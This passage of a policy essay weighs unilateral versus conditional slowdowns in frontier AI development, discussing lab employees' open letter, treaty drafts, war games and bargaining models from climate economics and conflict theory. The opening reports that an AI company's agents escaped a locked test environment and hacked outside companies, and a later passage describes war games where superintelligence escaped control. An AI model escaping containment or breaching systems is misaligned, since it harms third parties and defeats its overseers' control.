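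The best-known appeal of this kind is "Pacing the Frontier", a statement published on 28 July 2026 by more than 1,200 employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Meta and other AI companies. Nolan (2026) reported it in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. A week earlier, OpenAI had revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked test environment and hacked into at least two outside companies. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). So a company can stop by itself, at least briefly, after its own systems have failed. The employees were concerned with a longer slowdown, which a company would have to maintain while its competitors kept going.

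Employees of frontier AI labs wrote in an open letter, reproduced in full in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that every company and country was "under intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow that acceleration". They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", meaning AI that does AI research. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes that they did not ask for a stop or a pause.

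The letter therefore falls short of Krueger's first step, in which the leaders themselves would commit to something. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement, and Amodei signed it, but neither company promised to slow down if the others did. Support was also uneven. By one count in Mowshowitz's article, based on LinkedIn staff numbers, about 10 per cent of Anthropic's employees had signed by the evening of the 28th, against 3 per cent at OpenAI and 2 per cent at Google and its DeepMind laboratory. He found Elon Musk's xAI conspicuously missing. A missing company matters more for a conditional pause than for most campaigns, because one leading developer that stays out can prevent the pause from taking effect.

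Several signers explained why they wanted coordination first. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally". His colleague Dean Ball thought a commitment from the United States and China would be enough to begin with, because it would sway many others. Geoff Penington, also of OpenAI, mentioned antitrust law, which generally forbids competitors from agreeing to hold back their products. If he is right, the companies may need the US government's permission before taking the step Krueger puts first.

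Nate Soares, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that campaigns for a halt, thought the letter played down the danger. He complained that "emerging risks" could mean either today's hacking incidents or the extinction of humanity. Mowshowitz replied that the ambiguity was deliberate and attracted more signatures. But the ambiguity also means the signers have not agreed on what would justify a slowdown, and they would have to agree on that before anyone could make a precise conditional offer.

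### Waiting for a danger sign

Restraint can be conditional on the technology as well as on other countries. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty*, an article on the Effective Altruism Forum, proposes a treaty whose limits would apply only once AI models came close to endangering the whole world. In a fuller version, the supporter in Astral Codex Ten's dialogue proposes that the two countries build the machinery for a pause, agree on a red line that would activate it, and agree on green lines for the control methods they would need before resuming.

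Governments may find such a treaty easier to sign because their companies can carry on for now. But the red line would take effect just when one developer was close to an extraordinary advance and its government had the most to lose by complying. Officials would also have to agree that someone had reached the line.

The AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, has run about 100 war games on the arrival of superintelligence. Its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, discussed them in an 80,000 Hours interview recorded in July 2026, *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. In a good number of the games, players representing the United States and China agreed on drastic measures such as unplugging their data centres, but usually too late, for example after a superintelligent system had already escaped control. War games reflect what their players think is plausible, which is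 weaker than evidence of what governments would do. But these games suggest that agreeing on an early trigger may matter more than agreeing on the principle in advance.

### When each side waits for the other

The main weakness of a conditional offer is that both sides can make one, and each can then point to the other as its reason for doing nothing. On 8 September 2026 Bessent explained why the United States would not slow down: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." At about the same time, China's state broadcaster CCTV published a post demanding that Washington "first prove that the rules are equally effective against its own companies", which many observers took as Beijing's terms for talks. Both statements appear in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a report from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank.

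The wording of a conditional promise can cause a deadlock even between people who want a deal. If Anna promises to close her bakery on the Sunday after Marek first closes his, and Marek promises the same about hers, both shops can stay open forever without either baker breaking a promise. They can avoid this by signing an agreement to close both shops on the first Sunday after both have signed. Governments can do the same with a treaty that takes effect only when all the named states have ratified it.

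Marek could still put off signing. Staying open earns him 100 a week and a joint closure would earn him 150, so each week of delay costs him 50. He would accept that cost if he hoped Anna would close by herself, which would earn him 170. Anna can remove this hope by making it clear that she will never close alone. Similarly, a government undermines its conditional offer if it hints that it might halt anyway, so conditional restraint and halting first can conflict.

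Marek can count the 50 he loses by delaying, but governments have a harder time seeing what they lose. A government that thinks superintelligence is far off, or that it can control it, may feel that it loses nothing by waiting, or even gains. Kokotajlo suspects that China's leaders feel this way now. He thinks they probably don't take loss of control very seriously and believe that time is on their side.

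Supporters of conditional restraint can reply that a public offer makes waiting harder to justify. Bessent's argument holds only while Beijing has not offered to pause. If Xi announced that China would stop training above a certain size on the day the United States did, and would admit inspectors, Bessent would have to find another reason or explain to American voters why he was turning the offer down. The Center for American Progress made a similar point about his remarks, though it acknowledged that the American position might stay the same whatever China did.

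An American offer could embarrass Beijing too. At the launch of China's World AI Cooperation Organization, Xi said that governments should "ensure that AI is always under human control". He would have trouble reconciling that with a flat refusal, especially in front of the governments that China wants to recruit. He would face much less trouble at home, because his government can control how the press reports an American offer, whereas Washington could not control how the American press reported a Chinese one. Public offers may therefore put more pressure on Washington than on Beijing, a drawback for Americans who hope to use one against China.

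The offer also has to be precise enough to accept. The Chinese side has suggested "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm, but wants to separate genuine security threats from "merely technological competition". American officials could agree to that without slowing AI development. A government could also attach terms that it knows the other side will reject, such as a permanent American lead or the immediate end of all chip controls, and then blame the other side for the failure. The Astral Codex Ten supporter accepts that China might refuse an early offer, but thinks the two countries could at least draft a framework to use after a serious accident.

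Domestic rules can sometimes meet a rival's condition without anyone halting AI development. The Center for American Progress found that the United States had already done much of what the CCTV post demanded. State attorneys general were investigating OpenAI, and an Illinois law will require independent audits of frontier developers from January 2028. The main gap was that the federal government kept its framework for approving new models secret. The voluntary White House accord of late September also provides for an external auditor.

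Some measures don't need a condition. The think tank proposed that both countries publish their research on keeping AI under control, and argued that the United States might gain by publishing even if China did not, since Chinese developers could use the results to make their own models safer. A condition makes more sense when a measure reduces a country's lead. The matching promises on outside evaluators that Amodei and Altman made in September fall between these two cases, since an evaluator slows a company down a little but also protects it. Psychologists have tested in the laboratory whether a rival responds better to a conditional offer or to an unconditional concession, as a later section describes.

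### Rewards and shared interest in two early plans

An agreement between two governments would still leave others free to build superintelligence. A plan for a halt therefore has to explain why the first two would agree and why everyone else would follow.

*A Narrow Path*, published in 2024 by the London campaign group ControlAI, proposes that countries first pass laws to prevent the development of superintelligence for twenty years. They would then create an international oversight system with a joint laboratory whose benefits member states would share. Members would gain safer technology and some assurance that nobody else was secretly building superintelligence. A small country with no frontier laboratory might find this attractive, because it would get results it could not produce itself. The offer is weaker for a government whose own companies expect to reach the same results first.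 To win over China or the United States, ControlAI depends more on fear of the technology than on the laboratory.

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who heads the Future of Life Institute, appeals to self-interest in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He argues that nobody could control AI that surpassed people in every domain, so a country that won the race would gain nothing. Tegmark, who co-founded the institute, makes a similar argument. A government that accepts it has reason to stop regardless of what its rival does, and also to make sure its rival stops.

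Aguirre also wants to govern AI through its chips. Only a few companies can make the most advanced ones, so their host governments could require limits built into the hardware. That would give the United States and its allies leverage over countries that never accepted his argument about control, though less over China, which wants to make its own chips.

Chips could be a reward instead, but the Carnegie Endowment (2026), another Washington think tank, argued in May that the United States should not ease its export controls in return for Chinese promises on AI safety. It preferred a narrow conversation about extreme risks, which it thought was now possible because concern was "no longer one-sided". It cited the Shanghai AI Laboratory's own evaluations for extreme risks. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, said the results resembled his company's. Concern among scientists is a good sign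 for plans that rely on shared fear, but Kokotajlo's doubts are about the leaders.

### The MIRI draft

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They reject a halt by one country: "If only cautious actors stop, other parties will continue the march toward superintelligence." They estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in around six months. If the United States and China made an agreement that nobody enforced elsewhere, the next country might catch up in a couple of years.

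Their treaty would forbid training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold in the EU's AI Act. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. The low limit matters for who would join, because countries that hoped to train a model like DeepSeek-R1 would have to give up the idea. By their estimate, that Chinese model from early 2025 took about four times the limit. Nobody outside monitored facilities could keep more than sixteen Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, in one place.

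Scher and colleagues expect the rest of the world to accept these terms, writing that a coalition including the two powers "would likely be able to attract nearly all other states". They propose that the coalition offer members security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses, and impose economic sanctions on states that hold out. As a last resort, it would disrupt another country's attempt to build superintelligence. They expect the gentler measures to be enough for most governments once those governments understand the risks.

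Persuasion might not go that far. The United States and China would be the first members of the council that runs the agreement, and Scher and colleagues want to limit how many parties can change the agreement so that it can adapt quickly. India or France would have to accept inspections and a cap on its companies under rules that two foreign powers wrote. But few governments could hold out for long if both Washington and Beijing cut off their chips. Today a country that falls out with one power can often turn to the other, and the agreement would remove that option.

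The bigger gap is in how the first two countries come to agree. Sanctions and shared infrastructure can bring in a third country only after those two have agreed, and Scher and colleagues mainly expect shared fear to bring the two together. They want each government to be able to verify the other's compliance independently, so that neither has to trust the other. But verification helps governments that already want a deal. Scher and colleagues admit that "there does not yet exist the political will" for the agreement, and they propose having the text ready for when leaders do act and building up to the agreement in stages. They accept that the United States would give up its technological lead, so their draft contains nothing to reassure Americans who value that lead for its own sake, unless those Americans fear superintelligence more.

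### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's Plan A, which Kokotajlo and his colleagues published in July 2026, gives a fuller account of China's motives. It is a story that runs to 2040, and the project's announcement, *AI 2040*, presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group thinks people can't prevent superintelligence for good but can delay it until the world is ready. In the story, an American president acts as wisely as possible and other governments behave as they would in real life, so the Chinese reaction has to be believable.

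The two countries reach a deal in 2029. They declare where their chips are and suspend new training while they negotiate and install monitoring equipment. They then resume training under a shared capability limit, which they raise together. In the mid-2030s, when AI reaches the level of the best human experts, they pause and use those systems to work on controlling anything stronger. The section after next discusses whether such a pause could last.

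In the plan, Beijing agrees mainly because it is losing. *Executive summary*, a reader's unofficial digest, quotes the plan: "The more powerful AI gets, the scarier it will be to fall behind." Scott Alexander, who contributed to the plan, writes in *Introducing Plan A* that China shares some American worries about AI but is also behind, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor".

The deal gives China something that McGuire would refuse. Companies in both countries would have to publish how they train their models, so the United States would lose its lead in methods. In return it would keep some of its advantage in computing power. Kokotajlo calls the loss of secrecy "a serious concession to China" and says negotiators could add or remove concessions until both sides accepted. This at least partly answers the objection that no Chinese government would sign a treaty that locked it into second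 place, though China would remain behind in chips.

Other countries would join for a share of the gains. Alexander mentions data centres on their territory, access to the best models and part of the future wealth. He says their membership "isn't strictly necessary", because no other country could do much with AI. Kokotajlo thinks the deal could not stay bilateral, since much of the chip supply chain is outside the two powers and other countries will build AI too. He wants the two powers to consult other countries from the start and expects most major ones to join within a year or two.

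Plan A uses threats mostly to keep members from leaving. The United States would put its new data centres in Mongolia and China would put its own in Canada, where the rival could seize them if the deal collapsed. Each country would then expect to lose what it had built since the agreement, so it would have less to gain from breaking it. The two governments also use pressure to settle disputes inside the deal. In one episode American officials want to ban a Chinese research method, the presidents argue by telephone, and "Xi agrees to ban this type of thing if the US does too", which is conditional restraint on a smaller scale.

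*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* argues that these arrangements would deter governments from signing, because each would place a growing part of its economy at its main rival's mercy, with no procedure for settling disagreements before a shutdown. The paper also questions whether China would feel it was losing. China trails in AI models but leads in batteries, electric cars, industrial robots, electricity generation and much else. A rising power might see little need for "one of the most invasive deals in world history".

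One of Plan A's authors replied that if China did catch up, or failed to see how much a gap of a few months could matter, that "significantly undermines our argument for why they'd want a deal". The author added that it would then be more plausible that the United States wanted one, because whoever is falling behind generally has more reason to sign. The concession matters for the choice between conditional restraint and halting first. If China would join because it was losing, an American halt that let it catch up would remove that reason. *Executive summary* also concludes that a treaty would be harder to reach without the American lead.

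A lead that gives China a reason to sign also gives the United States a reason not to, which counts against the plan. Kokotajlo thinks the United States is more likely than China to take loss of control seriously, but also more likely to feel that it is winning and should keep going. On balance, he guesses that the United States is less likely than China to want a deal. He and his colleagues put the chance of something like Plan A happening at between 5 and 20 per cent.

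### Regulating first and negotiating later

Kokotajlo has since moved some way towards the view that the United States should act first. The AI researcher Richard Ngo had objected that domestic worries about AI might drive policy in the United States and China more than the rivalry between them did. Kokotajlo came to agree that his group had conceded too much by assuming that the United States could not regulate AI until China did. He said that large parts of the American public already want regulation, whatever other countries do. He now wants the United States to regulate its own companies, then see how China behaves, and propose a deal if China "race[s] ahead recklessly".

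As a first step, he suggested a rule on how frontier companies use their computing power. He estimates that they use perhaps half of it for research and training. If they had to use 80 per cent to serve customers, he thinks American progress might slow by a quarter or a half, and customers would pay less. The government could enforce this fairly easily, because it would only need to know roughly what each data centre was doing.

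He expects China to catch up only a little, since its developers copy much of what American companies do, through published work, leaks and training on the answers of American models. He called an American slowdown "the most effective way to slow down Chinese AI progress". If so, the United States could regulate first and still have most of its lead when it negotiated. He stressed that he had not worked the idea through, and the amount of copying is uncertain. Still, unlike most arguments about conditional restraint, his distinguishes a modest domestic limit, which could begin without waiting for China, from a full halt, which would still depend on China accepting it.

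Kokotajlo would also either enforce the chip controls properly or repeal them. His reason is verification rather than leverage: he wants China to be able to prove its compliance if it one day accepts a conditional offer. If smugglers bring chips into China, its government may not know where they all are. Beijing could then want a deal and act in good faith but still be unable to prove it, because American inspectors would suspect that the missing chips were in a secret project.

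## What bargaining models say about giving something up before talks

Each camp in this debate predicts how a rival would bargain after a unilateral halt. Game theory can't test these predictions, but it can show which assumptions each one depends on. Economists have studied a close parallel for decades, in which one country cuts emissions before others agree to do the same. Political scientists have studied how deals fail when one side is about to grow stronger.

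### What a halt does to the terms

Most of these models start from the Nash bargaining rule, under which each side gets its outside option plus a share of the surplus. The shares are equal if neither side has any other advantage. Anna and Marek followed this rule when they split the gains from closing their bakeries on Sundays.

To apply the rule to a halt, suppose that a treaty between a leading country, L, and a follower, F, would be worth 100 to them in total. The numbers here are invented and measure how much each government values an outcome. If talks fail, both keep racing, which is worth 40 to L and 20 to F. The treaty therefore creates a surplus of 40, and each side gets half of it on top of its outside option, so L ends up with 60 and F with 40.

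This split is Nash's solution because it maximizes the product of the two sides' gains. If L gets x, then compared with racing, L gains x − 40 and F gains 80 − x. The product is largest when x is 60, halfway between 40 and 80.

Now suppose that L halts before the talks and F keeps racing. Without a deal, F would get 35 and L would get 25. The surplus is still 40, because F has gained what L has lost, but the rule now gives L 45 and F 55. L has given up 15 points and received nothing for them, as critics of halting first would expect.

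This loss doesn't depend on an even split. If L could take three quarters of the surplus, its terms would fall from 70 to 55, again a loss of 15. Uneven splits are probably common in real talks. *Pledge-and-Review Bargaining* (2018), which models negotiations like those behind the Paris climate agreement, derives an uneven version of Nash's rule whose weights reflect uncertainty about how much delay the parties will tolerate.

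### What a halt does to trust

So far F has assumed that L would keep its word. Suppose instead that L might sign the treaty, race in secret and win, which would leave F with nothing. F thinks there is a 0.4 chance that L is honest. Signing is then worth 0.4 × 40, or 16, to F, while racing is worth 20, so F refuses. It would sign only if it put the chance at 0.5 or more. Without a treaty, L gets its racing payoff of 40.

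A halt can change F's mind if a dishonest leader is less likely to halt than an honest one. Suppose that an honest L always halts and a dishonest L halts a quarter of the time. Out of 100 such leaders, 40 would be honest and all of them would halt, while 60 would be dishonest and 15 of them would halt. Since 40 of the 55 leaders that halt are honest, seeing L halt raises F's belief that L is honest from 0.4 to 0.73. F also has more to lose by signing than before, because racing alone is now worth 35, so it needs a belief of 35/55, or 0.64, to sign. Its belief is higher than that, so F signs.

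| | No deal (L, F) | Treaty terms (L, F) | Belief F needs | Belief F has | Does F sign? | L gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| L keeps racing | 40, 20 | 60, 40 | 0.50 | 0.40 | No | 40 |
| L halts first | 25, 35 | 45, 55 | 0.64 | 0.73 | Yes | 45 |
| L halts first and F gains more | 15, 45 | 35, 65 | 0.69 | 0.73 | Yes | 35 |

In the second row, L gets worse terms than a trusting F would have given it, but the treaty still gives it 45, compared with 40 from racing. In the third row, L loses more from the halt, perhaps because the talks drag on while F catches up. F still signs, but L gets only 35, less than it would have got from racing.

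Every point that the halt moves from L's outside option to F's worsens L's terms by one point. In this example, L can lose up to 20 points without regretting the treaty. If it loses between 20 and about 33, it gets a treaty that it regrets. Beyond that, F gains so much from the halt that it refuses to sign. Researchers use models built for AI to try to estimate how many months of halting would move that many points, which depends on how fast a rival catches up.

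L's government values racing at 40, and that number already includes the danger of superintelligence as the government sees it. If the government underestimates the danger, L's people might be better off with a treaty that gives L 35 and have no reason to regret it.

The example relies heavily on the assumption that a dishonest L rarely halts. If it halted half the time, F's belief that L is honest would rise only to 0.57, so F would refuse to sign and L would be left with 25. A dishonest L that expected F to sign after any halt would want to halt, since it could then cheat and win. So the halt has to involve giving up something that a cheat would badly want to keep. Admitting inspectors or breaking up the teams that train frontier models might qualify, because either would make secret racing harder.

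The example also assumes that the two sides set terms by Nash's rule as if both expected the treaty to hold. But L could compensate F for the risk of being cheated. If L kept racing and offered F 51, signing would be worth 0.4 × 51 = 20.4 to F, slightly more than racing. L would keep 49 and do better than it would by halting first.

This wouldn't work if F trusted L less. If F's belief were 0.3, it would need at least 67 points to sign, and L would rather race than accept the remaining 33. A halt would raise F's belief to 0.63, and L could then offer 56 and keep 44. But F might hold out for more, and if it got more than 60, L would again wish it had raced. On these numbers, L gives up less by offering better terms than by halting when distrust is mild, and a halt is worth considering only when distrust is deep.

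### When an early cut weakens the country that makes it

The best-known economic model of moving first supports critics of unilateral restraint. Hoel (1991), *Global environmental problems*, models a country that reduces its pollution by more than its narrow self-interest requires. Every country benefits from everyone's cuts but pays only for its own, so each keeps cutting until the next cut would cost it more than it gains. When one country makes extra cuts, the air is already cleaner, so further cuts are worth less to the others and they cut less.

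*Unilateral Emissions Abatement* (Sturm and Weimann 2004) gives a numerical example of the model with five countries. Without any special effort, the first country cuts emissions by 30 units and the others cut 47 each, for a total of 218. If the first country cares more about the environment and cuts 40, the others cut 46 each and the total is 224, so the first country's ten extra units raise the total by only six.

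If talks follow, Hoel's result is worse for the leader. As Sturm and Weimann explain, its early cuts weaken its bargaining position, and the countries agree on a smaller total reduction than if it had waited. A unilateral halt on AI could similarly lead to a treaty that is less favourable to the leader and also laxer, for example with a higher limit on training runs. Critics similarly say that the American ban on aerosols that damaged the ozone layer reduced Washington's leverage.

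Hoel's result depends on several assumptions that may not hold for AI. In the model, the other countries are purely self-interested and already know everything relevant, so a leader's example can't teach them anything. Hoel deliberately left out whether one country's action might lead others to behave similarly. The leader is also assumed to want the extra cuts, so it can't credibly threaten to reverse them, unlike a country that could restart AI training within weeks.

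Another assumption is that each cut is worth less once others have made theirs. That is reasonable for pollution, but the reverse may be true of superintelligence. If one uncontrollable system anywhere would be a disaster for everyone, a halt by the leader removes only part of the danger while its rival continues. The rival's halt would remove most of the rest, so halting becomes more valuable to the rival after the leader has stopped. Like Tegmark's argument, this applies only if the rival's government thinks it couldn't control what it was building.

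### When there is less left to negotiate

An early halt can reduce the chance of a treaty even when it makes the world safer. Konrad and Thum (2014), in *Climate Policy Negotiations with Incomplete Information*, modelled talks between governments that don't know each other's costs of cutting emissions. They found that when a country commits to deep cuts beforehand, the parties have less to gain by cooperating, which makes an efficient agreement less likely.

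Suppose L's halt removes some of the danger for both countries, so that having no treaty is now worth 32 to L and 42 to F. Nash's rule still gives them 45 and 55, as in the second row of the table. But the surplus has fallen from 40 to 26, and F now needs a belief of 0.76 before it will sign. F's belief is still 0.73, so it refuses.

Private information about costs makes this worse because each government can exaggerate what a treaty would cost it in order to get better terms. If each overstated its costs by 15 points, their demands would take up 30 points of the surplus. A deal would still be possible with a surplus of 40, but with a surplus of 26 the talks would fail even though a deal would have helped both sides.

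Konrad and Thum's result holds only if the halt itself provides much of what the treaty would have provided. Someone who thinks an American halt would remove most of the danger might accept a lower chance of a treaty in exchange. If a halt would remove very little of the danger unless China joined, it would hardly shrink the surplus from a treaty, and this objection would be much weaker.

### Making things worse before talks

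If early cuts weaken a country's position, doing the opposite may strengthen it. *Unilateral Participation*, a survey of such models by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (the UN's climate science body), cites Buchholz and Konrad (1994), who found that a country can gain bargaining power by increasing its emissions before it negotiates. The AI equivalent would be to speed up development to get better terms for slowing down. This strategy follows the same reasoning as a bargaining chip and carries the same risk if the talks fail.

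The IPCC also cites Endres and Finus (1998), who studied how growing environmental concern in one country can harm negotiations. The Nash rule provides one possible reason. If L's voters became more afraid of superintelligence, so that racing was worth 30 to L instead of 40, L's share of the treaty would fall from 60 to 55. But the surplus would rise to 50, giving both governments more reason to agree. Campaigners who frighten the public about AI could therefore worsen their own government's terms while making a treaty easier to reach.

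Moving first can also serve a country's own interest. In Sturm and Weimann's version of the model, a leader that considers only its own interest cuts about 18 units instead of the 30 it would otherwise have cut, and the others make up part of the difference. Similarly, a country that publicly committed itself to racing could hope that a frightened rival would restrain itself more.

### Do followers behave as selfishly as the models assume?

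Sturm and Weimann also tested the model on 120 economics students, who played countries in groups of five for ten rounds. They paid the students according to how their countries did. In half of the groups, one student chose first and the others saw the choice before making their own. These leaders mostly began with cuts close to the best level for the whole group. A few followers cooperated, but most took advantage of the leader.

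The students may have been more selfish than governments, because Sturm and Weimann had taught them the theory beforehand, including the incentive to let others do the work. Sturm and Weimann also describe an earlier experiment by van der Heijden and Moxnes, in which the leader's example influenced the followers significantly, but not enough to give the leader a net gain. Neither experiment included negotiations, so the results are evidence about whether others copy restraint, not about the terms of a treaty.

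*Reciprocal Climate Negotiators* (2015) examines what happens if countries repay kindness with kindness and meanness with meanness. It finds that a coalition of all or most countries can then be stable under certain conditions. If every country is narrowly self-interested, however, the hope that others will follow one country's lead seems unfounded. Osgood's GRIT strategy relies on a similar kind of reciprocity.

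Trade can change the result. Copeland and Taylor showed in *Free trade and global warming* that under open trade, unlike in a closed economy, emission cuts by rich countries can lead poorer ones to cut out of self-interest. If Chinese developers depend on copying American models, as Kokotajlo claims, that would help a leader in a comparable way. If F's progress slowed when L stopped, F's outside option would rise less after a halt, and L would lose less in the talks.

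Countries may also learn from one another's measures. Chatterji, Ghosal and colleagues (2009), in *Unilateral measures and global emissions mitigation*, argue that early national steps can have benefits within and across countries, and use a model of learning over time to examine how global talks could build on those steps. Their model suits limited measures that a government can observe and improve, such as rules on testing AI, better than a halt that gives a rival one chance to respond.

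A conditional offer doesn't guarantee a response either. *The impact of the unilateral EU commitment* simulates climate talks to compare a 20 per cent emissions cut by the European Union alone with an offer to cut 30 per cent if other industrialised countries did so too. In the simulation, the offer didn't persuade the United States to make a similar cut, but changing how countries shared out the initial emission allowances could bring in a larger coalition than the Kyoto Protocol had in its first period. Like the example of L offering F 51 points, this suggests that improving a treaty's terms can sometimes achieve more than making a gesture outside it.

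### When an early cut reveals what a country knows

The Danish economist Urs Steiner Brandt accepted much of Hoel's reasoning but dropped the assumption that every country has complete information. In *Unilateral actions* (Brandt 2003), a country may know something about the cost of cutting emissions that others don't, and its cuts can reveal what it knows.

When countries can't learn about their own costs from another country's, a government wants its rivals to think its costs are high, so that they will do more of the work. It can prove this only by cutting so little that a low-cost country would be unwilling to do the same. Brandt concludes that unilateral action in this case doesn't set a good example.

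The result reverses if costs are the same everywhere. Suppose countries have done little because they think cuts may be expensive, and one of them pays for a thorough study and learns they are cheap. Announcing the result wouldn't convince the others, because a country that had found high costs would say the same thing to get them to cut. So the country makes cuts so deep that a high-cost country would lose by imitating them, even if the imitation fooled everyone. The others conclude that their own costs are low too and cut more.

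According to Brandt, a rational country would make the smallest cut that still rules out imitation, because any further cut is wasted. For AI, this favours restraint that is hard to imitate over restraint that is as large as possible. To prove that it could afford a halt, Washington would need to restrain itself only enough that a government expecting a halt to bring economic ruin would not have done the same.

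Brandt assumed that no country could verify another's claims, which he considered probably his most critical assumption. With good verification, a government could prove what it knew without cutting anything. For example, if Chinese inspectors could examine American evidence about the dangers of frontier models, Washington would have less need to prove its sincerity by halting development.

The assumption of shared costs only partly fits AI. Brandt found that unilateral action is worthwhile only when costs are similar enough across countries. The economic cost of a halt is probably similar in the United States and China, but the strategic harm is not. When the United States stops, China may gain ground, so seeing that the United States can withstand a halt would teach Beijing little about what China would lose by joining.

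Brandt also considered how one country's example could affect another's domestic politics. Industry groups lobby against regulation by claiming it would be expensive, and this argument becomes less persuasive once another country has shown otherwise. He suggests this would apply to countries with similar political systems, such as Western democracies. On that reasoning, an American halt might help British or French campaigners more than it would influence the Chinese leadership.

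Brandt warns that whoever moves first is likely to be disappointed. If several governments have different estimates of how others will respond, the one with the highest estimate will act, and that estimate is probably too high. He compares this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to overpay. The same caution applies to people who call for a country to halt first. They often expect others to join, as in the essay claiming that China "would certainly" do so, and they are the people most likely to have overestimated the response. Brandt allows an exception if moving first brings other rewards, as Danish subsidies for wind turbines might if the world later wanted to buy the turbines.

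### A cut that shows how much a country fears the danger

A government that halted AI development would probably want to show that it feared superintelligence, and not just that it could tolerate a halt. *Unilateral actions as signals of high damage costs* (Brandt and Nannerup, 2013) models a situation closer to this case. Each country knows how much damage pollution would do to it but not how much it would do to others. Before talks begin, a country facing high damage cuts its emissions so far that a country facing low damage would not find it worthwhile to cut as much. The others then believe that the country faces high damage, and everyone cuts more under the treaty.

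A country can signal that it faces more damage from pollution by making larger cuts, because it gains more from cleaner air and so can tolerate them. A halt on AI would work the same way if a government that truly feared losing control of AI found it easier to give up its next models than one that was only pretending. But a government with a weak AI industry would also find a halt easy, so its rivals would need to rule out that explanation before treating the halt as a sign of fear.

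The gains also depend on what Brandt and Nannerup assume about the treaty. In the agreements they consider, negotiators who believe that one country faces high damage take the problem more seriously and accept stricter limits for everyone. The country that sent the signal then has to make larger cuts too, so it could gain or lose overall. Brandt and Nannerup concentrate on the case where it gains. If it would lose, it does better by appearing unconcerned and polluting more before the talks.

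They also assume that all parties comply with the treaty, which leaves out the fear that kept F from signing in the earlier example. A Chinese government might be convinced that Americans feared superintelligence and still suspect that they would build it in secret, perhaps because they feared China would build it first. A halt that convinced China of Americans' fear therefore wouldn't necessarily convince it that they would comply with a treaty.

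### When the balance of power moves after a deal

Even two honest governments may struggle to make a treaty last if one of them is becoming stronger. The political scientist James Fearon examined this problem in *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995). War is costly for both sides, so in principle they should always be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. For example, a state with an 80 per cent chance of winning should be able to settle for about 80 per cent of what is at stake, according to *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's argument to superintelligence.

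Fearon found two main reasons why rational governments may fail to settle. One is that they have private information about their strength and resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, a problem that signals are meant to solve. The other is that they may be unable to commit to a bargain that both prefer. No higher authority can punish a state that breaks its word, so a promise is credible only if the state will have reason to keep it when the time comes.

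*Bargaining over power* (Chadefaux 2011) sets out a simple version of the commitment problem. Two states, A and B, divide a territory worth 1 in each of two periods, and they value both periods equally. If they fight, the winner keeps all of it. A is growing, so its chance of winning a war will rise from 0.3 today to 0.7 tomorrow. Fighting now is worth 0.7 × 2, or 1.4, to B, minus the cost of war. If B doesn't fight, the most it can get today is the whole territory, worth 1. Tomorrow A will concede only as much as B could get by fighting then, which is 0.3 minus the cost of war. B's total from waiting is therefore at most 1.3 minus the cost of war, which is less than it gets by fighting now, so B attacks today even if A offers it everything.

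A could promise to be generous tomorrow, but it would have no reason to keep the promise once it was stronger. In general, if p1 and p2 are A's chances of winning in the two periods, c is B's cost of war and d is the weight that B puts on tomorrow compared with today, peace fails when

p2 > p1 × (1 + d)/d + c × (1 − d)/d.

When B cares equally about both periods (d = 1), B fights if A's chance of winning more than doubles. The less B cares about the future, the more A's chance has to rise before B fights.

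*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) traces the several kinds of commitment problem Fearon had identified to one cause, a large and rapid shift in power. If the shift is big and fast enough, Powell wrote, "the once-weak bargainer is certain to want to renege." Slow changes are less dangerous. According to a summary of Powell's article on adambrown.info, Fearon had shown that peace is possible when capabilities change at a constant rate, since the parties can adjust their bargain as they go along.

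One case Powell covers is bargaining over things that affect future bargaining power, and his examples include the fate of Czechoslovakia in the Munich crisis of 1938. A lead in AI works the same way, because a country that trades it away has less to bargain with in every later round. A treaty signed while L was ahead might give L 60 points and F 40. If the treaty let F keep building chip factories until racing was worth 35 to F and only 25 to L, F could threaten to leave unless it received 55. L might foresee this and refuse to sign.

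Chadefaux points out that governments can negotiate over power itself, whereas these models treat shifts in power as something that happens to the parties. In his model, war never occurs if the rising state can give up some of its capabilities now, because it then won't be strong enough to break its promise later. States have done this by limiting weapons and creating demilitarised zones. An AI treaty could do it by capping each side's chips as well as its training runs. A law that restricts a government's own choices can also make its promises more credible, which is the idea behind Thomas Schelling's work on tied hands.

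Chadefaux shows that negotiations over power can fail if there are more than two parties, or if one side values the future more than the other does. Domestic politics can also get in the way. Even a sincere concession may be too late or too small. On 30 July 1914 the French prime minister, René Viviani, ordered troops to withdraw ten kilometres from the German border, but the two countries were at war within days.

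Whether an American halt would ease or worsen the commitment problem depends on which country is about to gain power. If China is steadily closing the gap, as McGuire believes, the United States is the declining side. By halting first, it would speed up its own decline and give China more reason to renegotiate any treaty later. But if American companies are close to building superintelligence, China faces a sudden loss of power and might act first, as FP Analytics warned. In that case, an American halt is the kind of concession Chadefaux recommends, because the rising side gives up the capability the other side fears.

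A halt would reassure Beijing only if Washington gave up something it couldn't quickly get back. Hoel's model implies that a halt protects American bargaining power if the research teams and data centres stay ready to restart, but China would then still be exposed to the same sudden shift in power a few months later.

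## How long a leading country could stop before a rival caught up

In the bargaining example, the leading country could lose up to 20 points by halting and still prefer the resulting treaty to racing. How soon it would lose them depends on its catch-up time, which is how long it could stop before a rival that kept going caught up.

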